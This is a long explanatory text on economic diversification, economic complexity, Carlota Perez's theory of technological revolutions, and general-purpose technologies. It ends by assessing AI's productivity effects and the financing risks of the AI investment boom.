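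Economists also disagree about whether individual countries follow the curve. Imbs and Wacziarg found similar U-shaped patterns across countries and within them. *Revisiting Economic Diversification* (Assem, Gatti and Lederman, 2024) also finds a U in 57 years of data on employment, value added and exports, but it comes mainly from differences between countries, not from changes within them. Bahar and colleagues identified 23 economies that rose from below-median income to the top quarter between the 1960s and 2020. About half ended up with more diversified exports and half with more concentrated ones.

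Nearly all of these studies find the first stage, but whether they find the second depends on the sample, the categories and the measure. The second stage therefore isn't a reliable guide to what a particular rich country will do.

### Concentration and unstable growth

A concentrated economy is riskier for the same reason as an investor with only two shares. Suppose growth in each industry has the same standard deviation, σ (its typical distance from average), and every pair of industries has the same correlation, r. With fixed shares, the variance of the economy's growth is

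σ² × (r + (1 − r) × HHI).

If σ is 10% and the industries are unrelated (r = 0), shares of 60%, 20% and 20% give a standard deviation of 6.6%, and equal thirds give 5.8%. At r = 0.5, the figures are 8.5% and 8.2%, so diversification helps much less when industries have good and bad years together.

Koren and Tenreyro (2007), in *Volatility and development*, asked why growth is so much less steady in poor countries than in rich ones. They considered three reasons:

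- Poor countries specialize in fewer industries, and in ones with less stable growth.
- They suffer more shocks to the whole economy, for instance from bad economic policy.
- The shocks to the whole economy tend to coincide with shocks to the industries they specialize in.

Their data, for 42 countries from 1963 to 1998, support the first two reasons but not the third. As countries develop, production moves towards steadier industries and national shocks become milder, but how closely the two kinds of shock coincide doesn't change systematically. The data also give some evidence that concentration falls early in development and rises later. A rich country can therefore concentrate its production further without becoming less stable, if it concentrates on steady industries.

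### Economic complexity

A count of industries leaves out what they make. In 2009, the physicist César Hidalgo and the economist Ricardo Hausmann proposed a measure that estimates a country's productive know-how from its exports. They reasoned that a jet engine requires many kinds of knowledge that are hard to write down or copy, so only countries that already have most of them can make one.

The calculation starts with revealed comparative advantage: a country counts as an exporter of a product if the product's share of its exports is at least as large as the product's share of world exports. Next come two counts. A country's diversity is the number of products it exports in this sense, and a product's ubiquity is the number of countries that export it. Here is a hypothetical world of three countries:

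| Country | Exports | Diversity | Average ubiquity of its products | Average diversity of its products' exporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | jet engines, cars, shirts | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| B | cars, shirts | 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| C | shirts, diamonds | 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Ubiquity alone overstates how advanced C is. It puts C level with A because only C exports diamonds, but diamonds are rare because of geology, and C makes little else. The last column corrects for this by taking the average diversity of the countries that export each product (3 for jet engines, 2 for diamonds) and then averaging these figures over each country's exports, which puts C last.

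Repeating these averages many times would bring all countries to the same value, so the economic complexity index uses the pattern of differences that fades most slowly. The index is the eigenvector for the second-largest eigenvalue of a matrix that records which countries export the same products, and it is rescaled to have a mean of zero. In this example, it ranks the countries A, B, C.

Hidalgo and Hausmann found that complexity rises with income, and that countries whose exports are more complex than their income would suggest tend to grow faster afterwards. Rodrik reported a similar result with a simpler index. He and Hausmann scored each product by the average income of the countries with a comparative advantage in it, so jute scored low and aircraft scored high, and then averaged the scores over each country's exports. China's exports were typical of a country six times as rich. Countries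 that started with a higher score grew faster between 1992 and 2003, even after controlling for initial income and education.

A high score on any such index may be a result of high income instead of a cause. Rodrik calculates his index from incomes, so it correlates highly with income "almost by definition", as he says. The complexity index avoids this problem because its formula contains no incomes. But rich countries also have better schools, reliable electricity and stable laws, which could produce both complex exports and growth. Rodrik found that education and institutional quality explained little of the difference in export quality between countries with the same income. That weakens this alternative explanation, although such broad measures could easily miss what an electronics factory needs.

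Export figures also include value added abroad, so a country that only assembles phones from imported parts can look more capable than it is.

Bahar and colleagues found that the complexity of exports rose with income in the economies that became rich, whether or not they diversified. This pattern is more consistent than the U, but the researchers chose these economies because they had become rich. To tell whether complexity causes growth, we would also need to know how often countries moved into complex products and stayed poor.

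### Growth that leans on a few technology industries

Growth in a leading industry can make an economy either more or less concentrated. In Bahar and colleagues' trade model, a small rise in one industry's productivity changes the HHI in proportion to

s × (s − HHI),

where s is the industry's share of production. Concentration rises only if s is greater than the HHI. In the 60–20–20 economy, where the HHI is 0.44, growth in the largest industry from 60% to 65% raises the index to 0.48. Growth in one of the smaller industries from 20% to 25% lowers it to 0.41. This is just arithmetic, so it holds whatever makes the industry grow, as long as the others shrink in proportion. A country that builds up a small chip industry therefore diversifies at first, and starts to concentrate only once chips are a large enough part of the economy.

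In the same model, the rise in national income is also proportional to s, the industry's share of production. A 10% productivity gain adds at most 2% to national income in an industry with a fifth of production, and at most 0.2% in an industry with a fiftieth. The improvements that raise income most are often the ones that increase concentration, so rising concentration is not a sign of unhealthy growth.

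Concentration can, however, make growth less stable, and the HHI may understate this risk. Suppose an economy has ten industries of equal size, and each industry's growth has a standard deviation of 10%. If the industries' growth rates are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the economy's growth is 3.2%. If four of them, say chips, servers, cloud computing and software, all depend on AI spending and always rise and fall together, it is 4.7%. The HHI is 0.10 in both cases, but in the second the economy is as exposed as if one industry made up 40% of it.

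Shares at current prices also reflect price changes, so a rise in chip prices can raise concentration even if the country makes no more chips. Employment may hardly change, because chip making needs few workers for the value it produces.

None of these studies shows that rich countries need to specialize in technology to keep growing, or that they would do better to spread support over more industries. In *Innovation Policies Under Economic Complexity*, Chacua, Gadgin Matha and colleagues (2024) say that people debating support for cutting-edge industries hardly consider its effect on growth. They argue that policy should start from the knowledge a country already has and from whatever is currently holding back its growth. On that view, a chip factory is worth subsidizing if local firms and workers can learn from it and use that knowledge elsewhere, and a high complexity score for chips is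 not enough to show that they will.

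## Perez's account of technological revolutions

Most of the models so far take the list of industries as given and describe how workers and spending move between them. Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan scholar of innovation, studies how the list itself changes. In her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, she argues that new technologies have remade the economy in five bursts since 1771. In each one, decades of speculation and upheaval led to a crash, and a broad boom followed if governments changed the rules. The theory helps explain how new industries arise and reshape old ones, but it predicts timing poorly.

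### How inventions become a revolution

A new technology usually improves slowly at first, quickly once producers settle on a standard design, and slowly again as the possibilities run out. Families of related technologies go through the same stages together. Electrical appliances for the home started with the refrigerator and the washing machine and ended with products such as the electric carving knife.

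In *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (2009; journal version 2010), Perez defines a technological revolution as a set of families of technologies that depend on one another and can also transform the rest of the economy. Computers and semiconductors depend on one another, since more sales of either mean more sales of the other. In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), Perez says green technologies don't qualify as a revolution because being an expert in solar power doesn't make someone an expert in wind.

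Each revolution also has a key input, usually a fuel or a material. This input must be cheap and getting cheaper, practically unlimited, useful almost everywhere, and able to make labour and capital more productive. Perez got this idea in the 1970s while studying why oil prices had jumped. She found that all the main technologies since the car used oil or electricity, or contained petrochemicals, and that microelectronics was getting cheaper just as oil was getting more expensive.

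| Start | Event that marks the start | Key input | Leading industries | New infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771, Britain | Arkwright's cotton mill opens in Cromford | Water power | Cotton, wrought iron, machinery | Canals, turnpike roads |
| 1829, Britain | Test of the *Rocket* locomotive | Coal | Steam engines, mining, railway building | Railways, telegraph, ports |
| 1875, US and Germany | Carnegie's steel plant opens in Pittsburgh | Steel | Steel ships, chemicals, electrical equipment | Transcontinental railways, steamship routes |
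| 1908, US | First Model T Ford | Oil | Cars, petrochemicals, home appliances | Roads, airports, electricity in every home |
| 1971, US | Intel announces its microprocessor | Microchips | Computers, software, telecommunications | Internet, digital networks |

The starting events showed investors and inventors what had become possible. Their immediate economic effect was probably too small to show up in statistics.

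A few new industries become a revolution through the techno-economic paradigm, Perez's term for the best-practice ways of producing and organizing that spread with the new technology. The paradigm covers which inputs are cheap, where profits seem likely and how to run a firm. Under mass production, successful firms made standard goods in huge numbers and had a pyramid of managers with fixed duties. Food companies and even tour operators copied these methods from car makers. With computing, the successful firm is more often a flexible network that serves many small markets. Competition forces firms to adopt the new methods, but most public institutions face no such pressure, and Perez estimates that they typically lag by twenty to thirty years.

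### Four kinds of industry

Perez sorts the industries in a revolution by what they contribute to it:

| Kind of industry | Role | Mass production | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Makes the key input | Oil, plastics | Semiconductors |
| Carrier | Uses the key input most visibly and spreads the paradigm | Cars, electrical appliances | Computers, software, mobile phones |
| Infrastructure | Extends markets for everyone | Roads, electricity networks | Internet |
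| Induced | Grows because the others need it, even if its own technology is ordinary | Suburban house building | Courier services |

During the mass-production revolution, cheap oil made driving affordable, and new roads let people live far from their work. Builders then put up houses at the edges of cities. Families in these houses needed cars and had room for refrigerators and washing machines. Once they had electricity for these, they could easily add a vacuum cleaner. Larger sales lowered the cost of each car and appliance, which brought in more buyers. House building also created a market for standardized building materials. The petrochemical industry supplied farmers with fertilizer, clothing makers with synthetic fibres, and almost everyone with packaging.

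Many of the new jobs were therefore outside the industries people associate with the revolution. In strategy+business' *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age?* (2017), Perez says that employment in construction, retail, services and government made up for the jobs technology had eliminated. This fits fairly well with the job gains Autor and Salomons found in industries that buy from fast-improving ones.

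### From irruption to maturity

Perez calls the spread of one revolution through the economy a "great surge of development". Each surge has two periods, installation and deployment, separated by a turning point. Installation consists of the irruption and frenzy phases, and deployment consists of the synergy and maturity phases.

Irruption begins when the previous revolution is running out of opportunities. Old industries still earn profits, but their owners have fewer good ways to reinvest them, so some investors back outsiders with new ideas. Perez (2004) explains in *Finance and technical change* that investors usually move before established producers because a producer has factories, skills and suppliers that suit the old methods, while an investor can sell up and leave. But investors can also be slow to move. The banker J. P. Morgan backed Edison's work on electricity in 1878 but later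 turned down Henry Ford because he thought cars were toys for the rich. In this phase governments mostly leave markets alone, and inequality starts to grow as old skills and whole regions lose their value.

During the frenzy, early successes make every similar project look safe. Investors paid for canals between almost any two rivers in the 1790s, railways between almost any two cities in the 1840s, and internet companies with hardly any revenue in the 1990s. Soon there is more money than the new industries can use, and the rest goes into property, gold or fraud. Old firms modernize or close, and governments tend to put few limits on finance. Inequality becomes extreme. By Perez's figures, the top 1% of Americans received 25% of all income in the 1920s.

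A crash then brings on the turning point, a time of recession, unrest and populist politics. Many investors are ruined, but the canals, railways or cables they paid for remain. Perez therefore sees the bubble as a wasteful but effective way to finance infrastructure that cautious lenders would never have funded on such a scale. Governments come under pressure to restrain finance and help those who have lost out.

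If they do, synergy follows. The new industries are large and profitable enough to lead the economy and pay for their own expansion, and finance supports them again. Governments keep up demand through public spending or redistribution. In the United States, the top 1% received only 10% of income by the 1950s.

In the maturity phase, markets become saturated and productivity growth slows. Producers look abroad for customers and cheaper labour, and investors look abroad for borrowers. British investors lent to American states for canals in the 1820s and 1830s, and Western lenders did much the same in developing countries in the 1960s and 1970s. Debt crises followed both times. The policies that supported the boom stop working, as many governments found in the 1970s, and investors with idle money start looking for the next revolution.

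This is the sequence for all five surges, from Perez (2015), in *From long waves to great surges*:

| Start | Bubble | Turning point | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Canal mania | 1793–97 | "Great British leap" |
| 1829 | Railway mania | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| 1875 | London-funded building in Argentina, Australia and the US | 1890–95 | Belle Époque in Europe, Progressive Era in the US |
| 1908 | Roaring Twenties | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US | Post-war boom |
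| 1971 | Internet, then housing and finance | 2000–03, and from 2008 | Not yet, according to Perez |

### Why institutions decide what follows

Perez doesn't think the boom is automatic. On her project page, *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, she points out that Hitler, Stalin and the Western democracies all had the technology of mass production and used it very differently. In the democracies, unions, minimum wages, welfare payments and home ownership gave ordinary workers the means to buy what the factories made.

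Business leaders often opposed these policies, even though they needed the customers, because a firm that raises pay alone gets little of the money back. For example, a firm might employ 1% of a country's workers and receive 1% of what workers spend. If it alone raises pay by $100 million, and its workers spend it all, only $1 million comes back as sales. If every firm raises pay by the same proportion, workers have $10 billion more to spend and the firm sells $100 million more. No firm has much reason to go first, so it takes a law or a national union agreement to make them all raise pay. Even then, the firm gains only if larger volumes cut its costs enough and there are idle workers and machines to produce the extra goods, conditions that mass production after a depression is especially likely to meet.

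In the 2025 interview, Perez lists three things that leading governments did before each golden age. They gave investment a direction and built a civil service able to manage it. They restrained monopolies and made finance serve production again. They also spent on welfare, education, health and infrastructure. After 1945, governments directed investment toward suburbanization and the Cold War, and military spending led to many of the inventions behind the computing revolution.

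The comparison between dictatorships and democracies is good evidence that technology doesn't determine how a society uses it. It is weaker evidence that these policies caused the boom, since Europe and Japan were also rebuilding after a war. Reforms also don't always come when Perez's account predicts. Bismarck introduced the welfare state that she gives as the model for much of Europe before the turning point of the third surge, in the 1880s.

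### How well the history fits

Five cases are very few for a theory with so many parts. Roehner (2003), in a review of *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, warns that firm conclusions are hard to draw when a mechanism has more than five adjustable features, because the features then outnumber the observations. Perez also checked the pattern against the same history in which she found it. Roehner greatly enjoyed the book and suggested collecting more cases from single industries, such as the arrival of nylon or jet airliners. Those cases would be a good test of how technologies spread, but not of the claim that whole economies go through a bubble, a crash and a golden age.

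The dates are also flexible. The five revolutions began 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart, an average of 50 years with a standard deviation of about 13, so a sixth could start anywhere from 2008 to 2034 and be within one standard deviation of the average. Perez also dates the Belle Époque inconsistently. In her 2015 paper, she puts it after the recession of 1890–95, but in the interview with Lebdioui she dates it from 1871 to 1914, so it starts four years before the revolution that supposedly produced it. This could be a slip in conversation, though she had earlier called the third surge "a peculiar case".

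Perez answers that the theory is a heuristic and "not a straitjacket", and that events recur in a regular order but vary in length. That is a fair defence of the theory as a way to read history, but it gives policymakers no reliable way to tell which phase they are in.

Perez's theory grew out of work on long waves, the idea that growth speeds up and slows down in cycles of about fifty years. The Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev proposed these cycles in the 1920s, and the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter later attributed them to clusters of innovation. The statistical evidence for them is weak because only about five could fit between the Industrial Revolution and today, and wars and depressions interrupt the record so often that a wave is hard to distinguish from chance. In 1940, Kuznets also asked why entrepreneurial talent should cluster every half-century.

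Perez answers Kuznets reasonably well. Talented people may be equally common at all times, but while an old paradigm is still profitable, suppliers, customers and lenders all favour products that fit it. Early integrated circuits, for instance, were used in little besides hearing aids and military equipment. Once the old opportunities run out, many projects that didn't fit the old paradigm get funding at about the same time.

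Perez largely agrees with the critics about the statistics. She abandoned long waves partly because Schumpeter's dates put the 1920s in a downswing, although the American economy was booming. Her great surges describe how far a technology has spread, so irregular GDP growth can't refute them. But this makes the theory harder to test. She says that researchers can check long waves against statistics, whereas great surges are "a historical narrative". A stricter version would need to specify in advance which measures of diffusion count, such as the share of homes with electricity, and what values would mark each phase.

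The sequence also varies between countries. It describes the countries where a revolution starts, but even among these, the turning point after 1929 lasted ten years longer in the United States than in Europe. Much of the third surge's bubble took place outside its core countries, in Argentina and Australia. South Korea industrialized rapidly while, on Perez's dates, mass production was maturing and computing was in its turbulent early decades. Countries that are catching up can adopt technologies from several surges at once, so their growth needn't follow the phases of any of them.

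Many crashes had nothing to do with a technological revolution. Britain's South Sea Bubble burst in 1720, half a century before Arkwright's mill. The crash of 2008 came from housing and credit, yet Perez counts it as a second collapse of the computing surge because, in her theory, money from a frenzy spills over into property. That may be right, but a theory that can explain a housing crash this way could explain almost any crash. Perez started with the revolutions and looked for crashes. A fairer test would list all major crashes and count how many came a few decades after a new key input.

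Perhaps the most serious objection is that some of the booms weren't widely shared. Just Two Things' *29 June 2022. Innovation* (2022), a futures research newsletter, notes that British wages were held down and unrest was common from 1797 to 1829, and that inequality was extreme and strikes were violent from 1893 to 1908. The political settlements came only at the end, with the Reform Act of 1832 and Britain's welfare reforms from 1906. Perez accepts that the gains reached different groups each time, starting with business owners and reaching factory workers only after 1945. This is reasonable as history, but it means the claim of a boom for the majority rests mainly on the post-war decades.

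### Why the computing boom is late

If the earlier pattern had held, deployment would have begun within about fifteen years of the 2000 crash. In 2025, Perez still considered the world to be at the turning point, and said that both this turning point and the installation period before it were the longest on record. *Articles and Blogs* summarizes her June 2022 explanation for the delay, which gives three reasons related to the technology and three related to its context. The main reasons are China and the separation of finance from production.

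The three technological reasons are that computing changes mental work more than manual work, that it has to spread across the whole world, and that its infrastructure came late. The microprocessor dates from 1971, but businesses began to use the internet widely only in the mid-1990s. The third contextual reason is that people live longer. *Why is Digital Transformation Taking So Long?* (Digital Economy Dispatch, 2022) reports that Perez thinks politicians and executives who stay in charge into their seventies and eighties delay new ideas.

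China matters because globalization weakens the link between a firm's workers and its customers. In the earlier example, a general pay rise brought the firm $100 million in sales, but if workers spend half of that money on imports, the firm gets only $50 million. Firms can also move production to where labour is cheap. In the 2017 discussion, Perez argued that low wages at home no longer hurt large companies as they once did, so businesses have less reason to accept a settlement like the post-war one.

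Perez argues that governments answered the crashes of 2000 and 2008 by rescuing investors instead of reforming the financial system. Investors could then earn more from rising asset prices than from funding production, and people who owned assets pulled ahead of people who lived on wages.

Each of these reasons is plausible, but six explanations for one delay, all given after it happened, add little support to the theory. The infrastructure explanation also undermines Perez's own dating. If a revolution can't really get going until its network exists, it would make more sense to date this one from the mid-1990s, and then the boom would hardly be late.

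Others think deployment has already happened. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in the newsletter Stratechery in 2021 that it covered the two decades after the dot-com crash. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) sets out the disagreement and the main evidence for Thompson's view, which is that companies such as Apple, Google and Amazon grew by reinvesting their own profits, as Perez says firms do during deployment. Just Two Things goes further and puts the computing surge near its end, with a new one due in the late 2020s. Roehner assumed in 2003 that synergy was already under way.

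Thompson and Perez disagree mostly about what deployment means. Thompson is right if it means that established producers pay for their own growth, but Perez has the better case if it means that most people share in the gains. Perez treats both as features of the same period because they occurred together after 1945. Experience since 2000 suggests that leading firms can thrive for decades without a broad boom. This supports Perez's view that institutions matter, but it contradicts the idea that the features of each phase arrive together.

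### What fixed categories miss

In the Ngai–Pissarides formula, a sector's employment changes by some percentage each year, so a new industry, which starts from zero, can never appear. In Perez's account, technological revolutions do create new industries, adding "whole new sections" to the input–output table, which records what each industry buys from the others.

A cheap key input can create an industry suddenly. Suppose customers would pay $100 for a product that needs 50 units of the input and $40 of other costs. At $1.50 a unit, the product costs $115 and nobody makes it. At $1 a unit, it costs $90 and a new industry starts. Before then, economists can't estimate an elasticity from sales data because the product has no sales.

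Technological revolutions can also change old industries. Coal mining existed long before 1829, but the railways gave it a new role. House building was already an ancient trade when the car changed where people could live. An estimate of demand for suburban houses made before most families could drive would soon have been useless, even if it was based on good data. The links Perez describes between industries also explain why chips, computers and software tend to boom and slump together.

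The theory is compatible with Bessen's demand curves. A revolution creates new industries near the start of the curve, where many wants are still unmet, while older industries approach the end. But the dates of a surge are a poor guide to when its industries stop hiring. American cotton mills went on adding workers long after 1829, the year Perez gives for the shift from the age of cotton to the age of steam.

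Perez's theory is more useful for deciding which industries to study than for forecasting their employment. It has no equation for how many people a new industry will employ or displace elsewhere. Once an industry exists, forecasting its employment still requires estimates of prices, incomes and productivity. An analyst using the theory in 1908 would have looked at what cheap oil made possible, including in house building and retail. For computing, in which Perez (2024) includes AI, an analyst would look beyond the companies that make the technology to the ordinary industries whose customers, locations or products it changes.

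## General-purpose technologies and the place of AI among revolutions

Economists have a simpler theory than Perez's to explain how one technology changes many industries. In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a general-purpose technology as one that is used widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. The theory helps explain why growth can arrive decades after an invention. AI seems to meet the three criteria, but meeting them doesn't show whether it belongs to the computing revolution or starts a new one.

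### One technology and its users

A faster chip lets a car maker design better engine controls, so research in car making earns a higher return. New uses enlarge the market for chips, which gives chip makers a reason to improve them again. The theory requires only the technology and its users, not the cluster of related technologies, the bubble, the crash or the political settlement in Perez's account.

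The term "general-purpose technology" is easy to overuse. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, point to lists that include the waterwheel, railways, lasers, the internet and even the factory system, and doubt that history has been long enough for so many separate revolutions. They suggest that some of these technologies are branches of more fundamental ones. Some economists treat computing and telecommunications as a single general-purpose technology, and AI could be a branch of it.

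General-purpose technologies don't speed up growth straight away. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, date the electrification of the United States to 1894–1930 and the era of information technology from 1971. Productivity growth tended to be lower in both eras than in other periods.

### Why factories took forty years to benefit from electricity

The economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the electric motor in 1990, when computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Factories probably first used electricity to drive machines in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). At the time, a steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The whole system turned all day, no matter how many machines were in use, and a breakdown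 could stop the factory.

Electricity changed this in three steps:

1. A large motor replaced the steam engine, but the shafts and belts stayed. In some textile mills one motor drove over a thousand looms.
2. Several motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines.
3. Every machine got its own motor, so the shafts could go.

Most of the benefit came with the last step. Energy was only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so cheaper power couldn't save much. But moving materials took over 20% of the average factory's wage bill, and factories without shafts could put their machines in the order of production. They could also use lighter, single-storey buildings and stop one section without stopping the rest.

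The table combines Devine's productivity figures with the shares of factory power that David and Wright report for 1919 and 1929. The share for 1900 comes from Damron (2025), *Gains from Factory Electrification*.

| Year | Electricity's share of factory power | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 10% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
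| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

Manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. On Devine's figures, factory output rose by 64% in that decade while hours worked fell by about 5%.

David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to old factories that still worked well enough. Replacing them wasn't profitable until they wore out or the savings grew. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper until after 1914–17, once large regional utilities had replaced small local plants. The labour market also contributed to the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. Damron cites estimates that electrification accounted for a quarter to a half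 of manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s.

Damron followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. National totals can't show whether electricity raised productivity or was just adopted by factories that were already productive. Mills that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that didn't, and extra capital and energy explained little of the gain in output per worker. At factories in other industries, average wages rose with electrification, most of all for the best-paid workers, while the labour share fell.

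The records also show that factories running on water power switched to electricity less often than those running on steam. Corporations switched more often than partnerships and sole owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant made switching more likely, but only within about 30 kilometres.

### The productivity J-curve

A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to retrain people and redesign how they work. National accounts mostly miss the value of this effort. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) show that measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later.

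Suppose a firm always has the same workers and machines and normally produces $100 a year. For two years, it spends a tenth of its effort on reorganizing. This creates an asset worth $20, which then earns $5 a year, a 25% return.

| | Before | During the two years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that statisticians count | $100 | $90 | $105 |
| Reorganization that they miss | $0 | $10 | $0 |
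| Measured TFP | 100 | 90 | 105 |
| True TFP | 100 | 100 | 100 |

True TFP stays the same because the reorganization should count as output while the firm creates it and as capital once the firm uses it. Measured TFP falls and then rises. If the technology also made the firm more efficient, that gain would be in addition to the measurement error. Growth figures become accurate again in the long run, when spending on reorganization settles at a steady rate.

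Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the hidden investment. If firms that buy $1 million of computers tend to be worth $3 million more, investors presumably value the training and new procedures that came with the machines at $2 million. By this method, American TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. If so, official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates.

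The method works only if markets value firms correctly. Monopoly profits or a bubble would also raise a firm's market value above the value of its equipment, and the calculation could count the difference as useful reorganization. The method is therefore least reliable during a boom, when people most want to know whether firms are making hidden investments.

### Firms that adopt AI

The clearest test of the J-curve for AI comes from American factories. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau surveys of AI use in 2017 and 2021, before generative AI spread. They found that a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity.

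A second method, meant to isolate cause and effect, gave a productivity loss of about 44%. This estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having people with AI skills, and McElheran and colleagues don't consider it typical. It also depends on the strong assumption that those skills affected productivity only through AI.

The early losses were mostly real rather than errors of measurement. Stocks of half-finished goods grew, and plants bought robots and cut staff. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. Early adopters later grew faster. At younger plants, the same rise in AI use was associated with about 2% more labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2021. But these gains were measured only at businesses that survived, so they overstate what a firm could expect when it first adopted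 AI.

Younger firms also did better in recent JPMorganChase Institute data on 124,000 small businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*, reports that the first-year gain associated with regular AI use disappeared among firms at least eight years old. A new firm can organize itself around AI from the start, whereas an old one has to change how it already works, much as older factories had to remove shafts and belts when they switched to electric motors.

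*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) finds that adopting AI in Europe raises labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment. This doesn't contradict the American result, because the gain comes from more capital per worker, which raises labour productivity but not TFP. Gains were concentrated in medium and large firms, and depended on spending on software, data and training. *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* (Siedschlag and Duran, 2025), a smaller study of one open European economy, finds average gains that were small, late and short-lived.

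Many firms still seem to be adding AI to their old ways of working, much as early factories attached an electric motor to the old shaft. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), executives say that most companies have given workers AI tools without working out what to do next. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, finds that AI agents speed up coding but create a bottleneck in code review, so software output rises by less than coding speed.

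In *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), nine in ten reported no effect from AI on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The same executives expected a 1.4% productivity gain over the next three. The theory predicts a delay like this, but a technology that would never raise productivity much would produce the same early results. The gains at young firms are better evidence that reorganization is the obstacle.

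### Part of the computing revolution or a new one

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI appears to meet the three criteria for a general-purpose technology. Perez sets a stricter standard for a revolution, which normally also involves a cheap key input and new infrastructure. Perez (2024) argues in *What Is AI's Place in History?* that AI depends on the microprocessor and the internet, and is therefore a third leap within the computing revolution they began.

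Perez compares AI with plastics, which spread in the 1930s, midway through the age of mass production. Plastics entered almost every industry, made many skills obsolete and ruined several countries that exported natural materials. She still counts them as part of the mass-production revolution, so in her view large effects alone would not make AI a new revolution. AI could also be a forerunner of the next revolution, as cheap steel was when it improved the railways in the 1860s before becoming the basis of a later one. AI might likewise combine with biotechnology and new materials in a sixth revolution.

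People who think AI begins a new revolution tend to stress what it can do. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's 2014 book *The Second Machine Age* compares computers taking over mental work with the steam engine taking over physical work. But by that comparison, the revolution began with the computer and AI continues it, which is close to Perez's view. A better argument for a new revolution is that AI can do work for which nobody could write step-by-step instructions, including research. Carollo and colleagues point to AI's part in resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in studying proteins. If AI speeds up invention in every field, it may create industries that have little to do with computing.

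Perez's point about dependence is also fairly weak, because every revolution on her list relied on earlier ones. Railways needed iron, cars needed steel, and computers needed electricity. It matters more whether AI brings a new key input, and the obvious candidate is cheap machine reasoning. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. But Perez's key input also has to be practically unlimited, and demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips. Timing can't settle the question either, although ChatGPT appeared 51 years after Intel's microprocessor, almost exactly the average gap between Perez's revolutions.

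Battelle Media's *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?* (2025) puts the choice in Perez's terms, in which a "big bang" is the event that starts a revolution. The two answers have different implications:

| | AI continues computing | AI starts a revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Key input | Cheap chips | Cheap machine reasoning |
| Infrastructure | The internet, already built | Data centres and power supply, still growing |
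| Industries likely to grow next | Ordinary industries that redesign their work around digital tools | Chips, data centres, electricity and AI developers, then industries that don't exist yet |
| Broad boom | Possible soon, with the right policies | Probably decades away |
| Role of government on Perez's account | Direct investment and spread the gains now | Leave room for experiments first |

For now, Perez's classification fits better, because AI still runs on the chips, software and networks of the computing era. It might no longer fit if AI-driven research produced a new group of industries with their own inputs. In the table, "grow" refers to output, not employment.

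### Whether the boom looks like installation

The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) places AI in Perez's installation period, the speculative build-up before a crash, and quotes her: "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash."

Recent borrowing makes the comparison more convincing. In December 2025, the Bank of England said the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, were still paying for most AI investment with their own cash, according to The Edge Singapore. It expected about half of the $5 trillion of investment over the next five years to come from outside the companies, largely as debt. By November 2026, it estimated that the hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues would more than double that year to over $305 billion. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth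 Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports.

The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This figure includes existing debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, so it isn't a forecast of losses (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). The Bank also called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the investor's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and the developer has new equipment, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If customers don't appear later, both firms lose money.

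Share prices had fallen sharply by November but still looked high on some measures, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026). The Bank thought these prices depended heavily on technology companies earning the profits that investors expect from AI.

Other features fit installation less well. Some AI developers are outsiders of the kind investors back early in a revolution, but much of the money comes from giants such as Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. When firms fund their own growth, it is a sign of deployment. Rich firms looking for somewhere to put idle money would also fit the end of one revolution and the start of another. The AI boom therefore shares features with three phases, and finance alone isn't enough to tell which one it belongs to.

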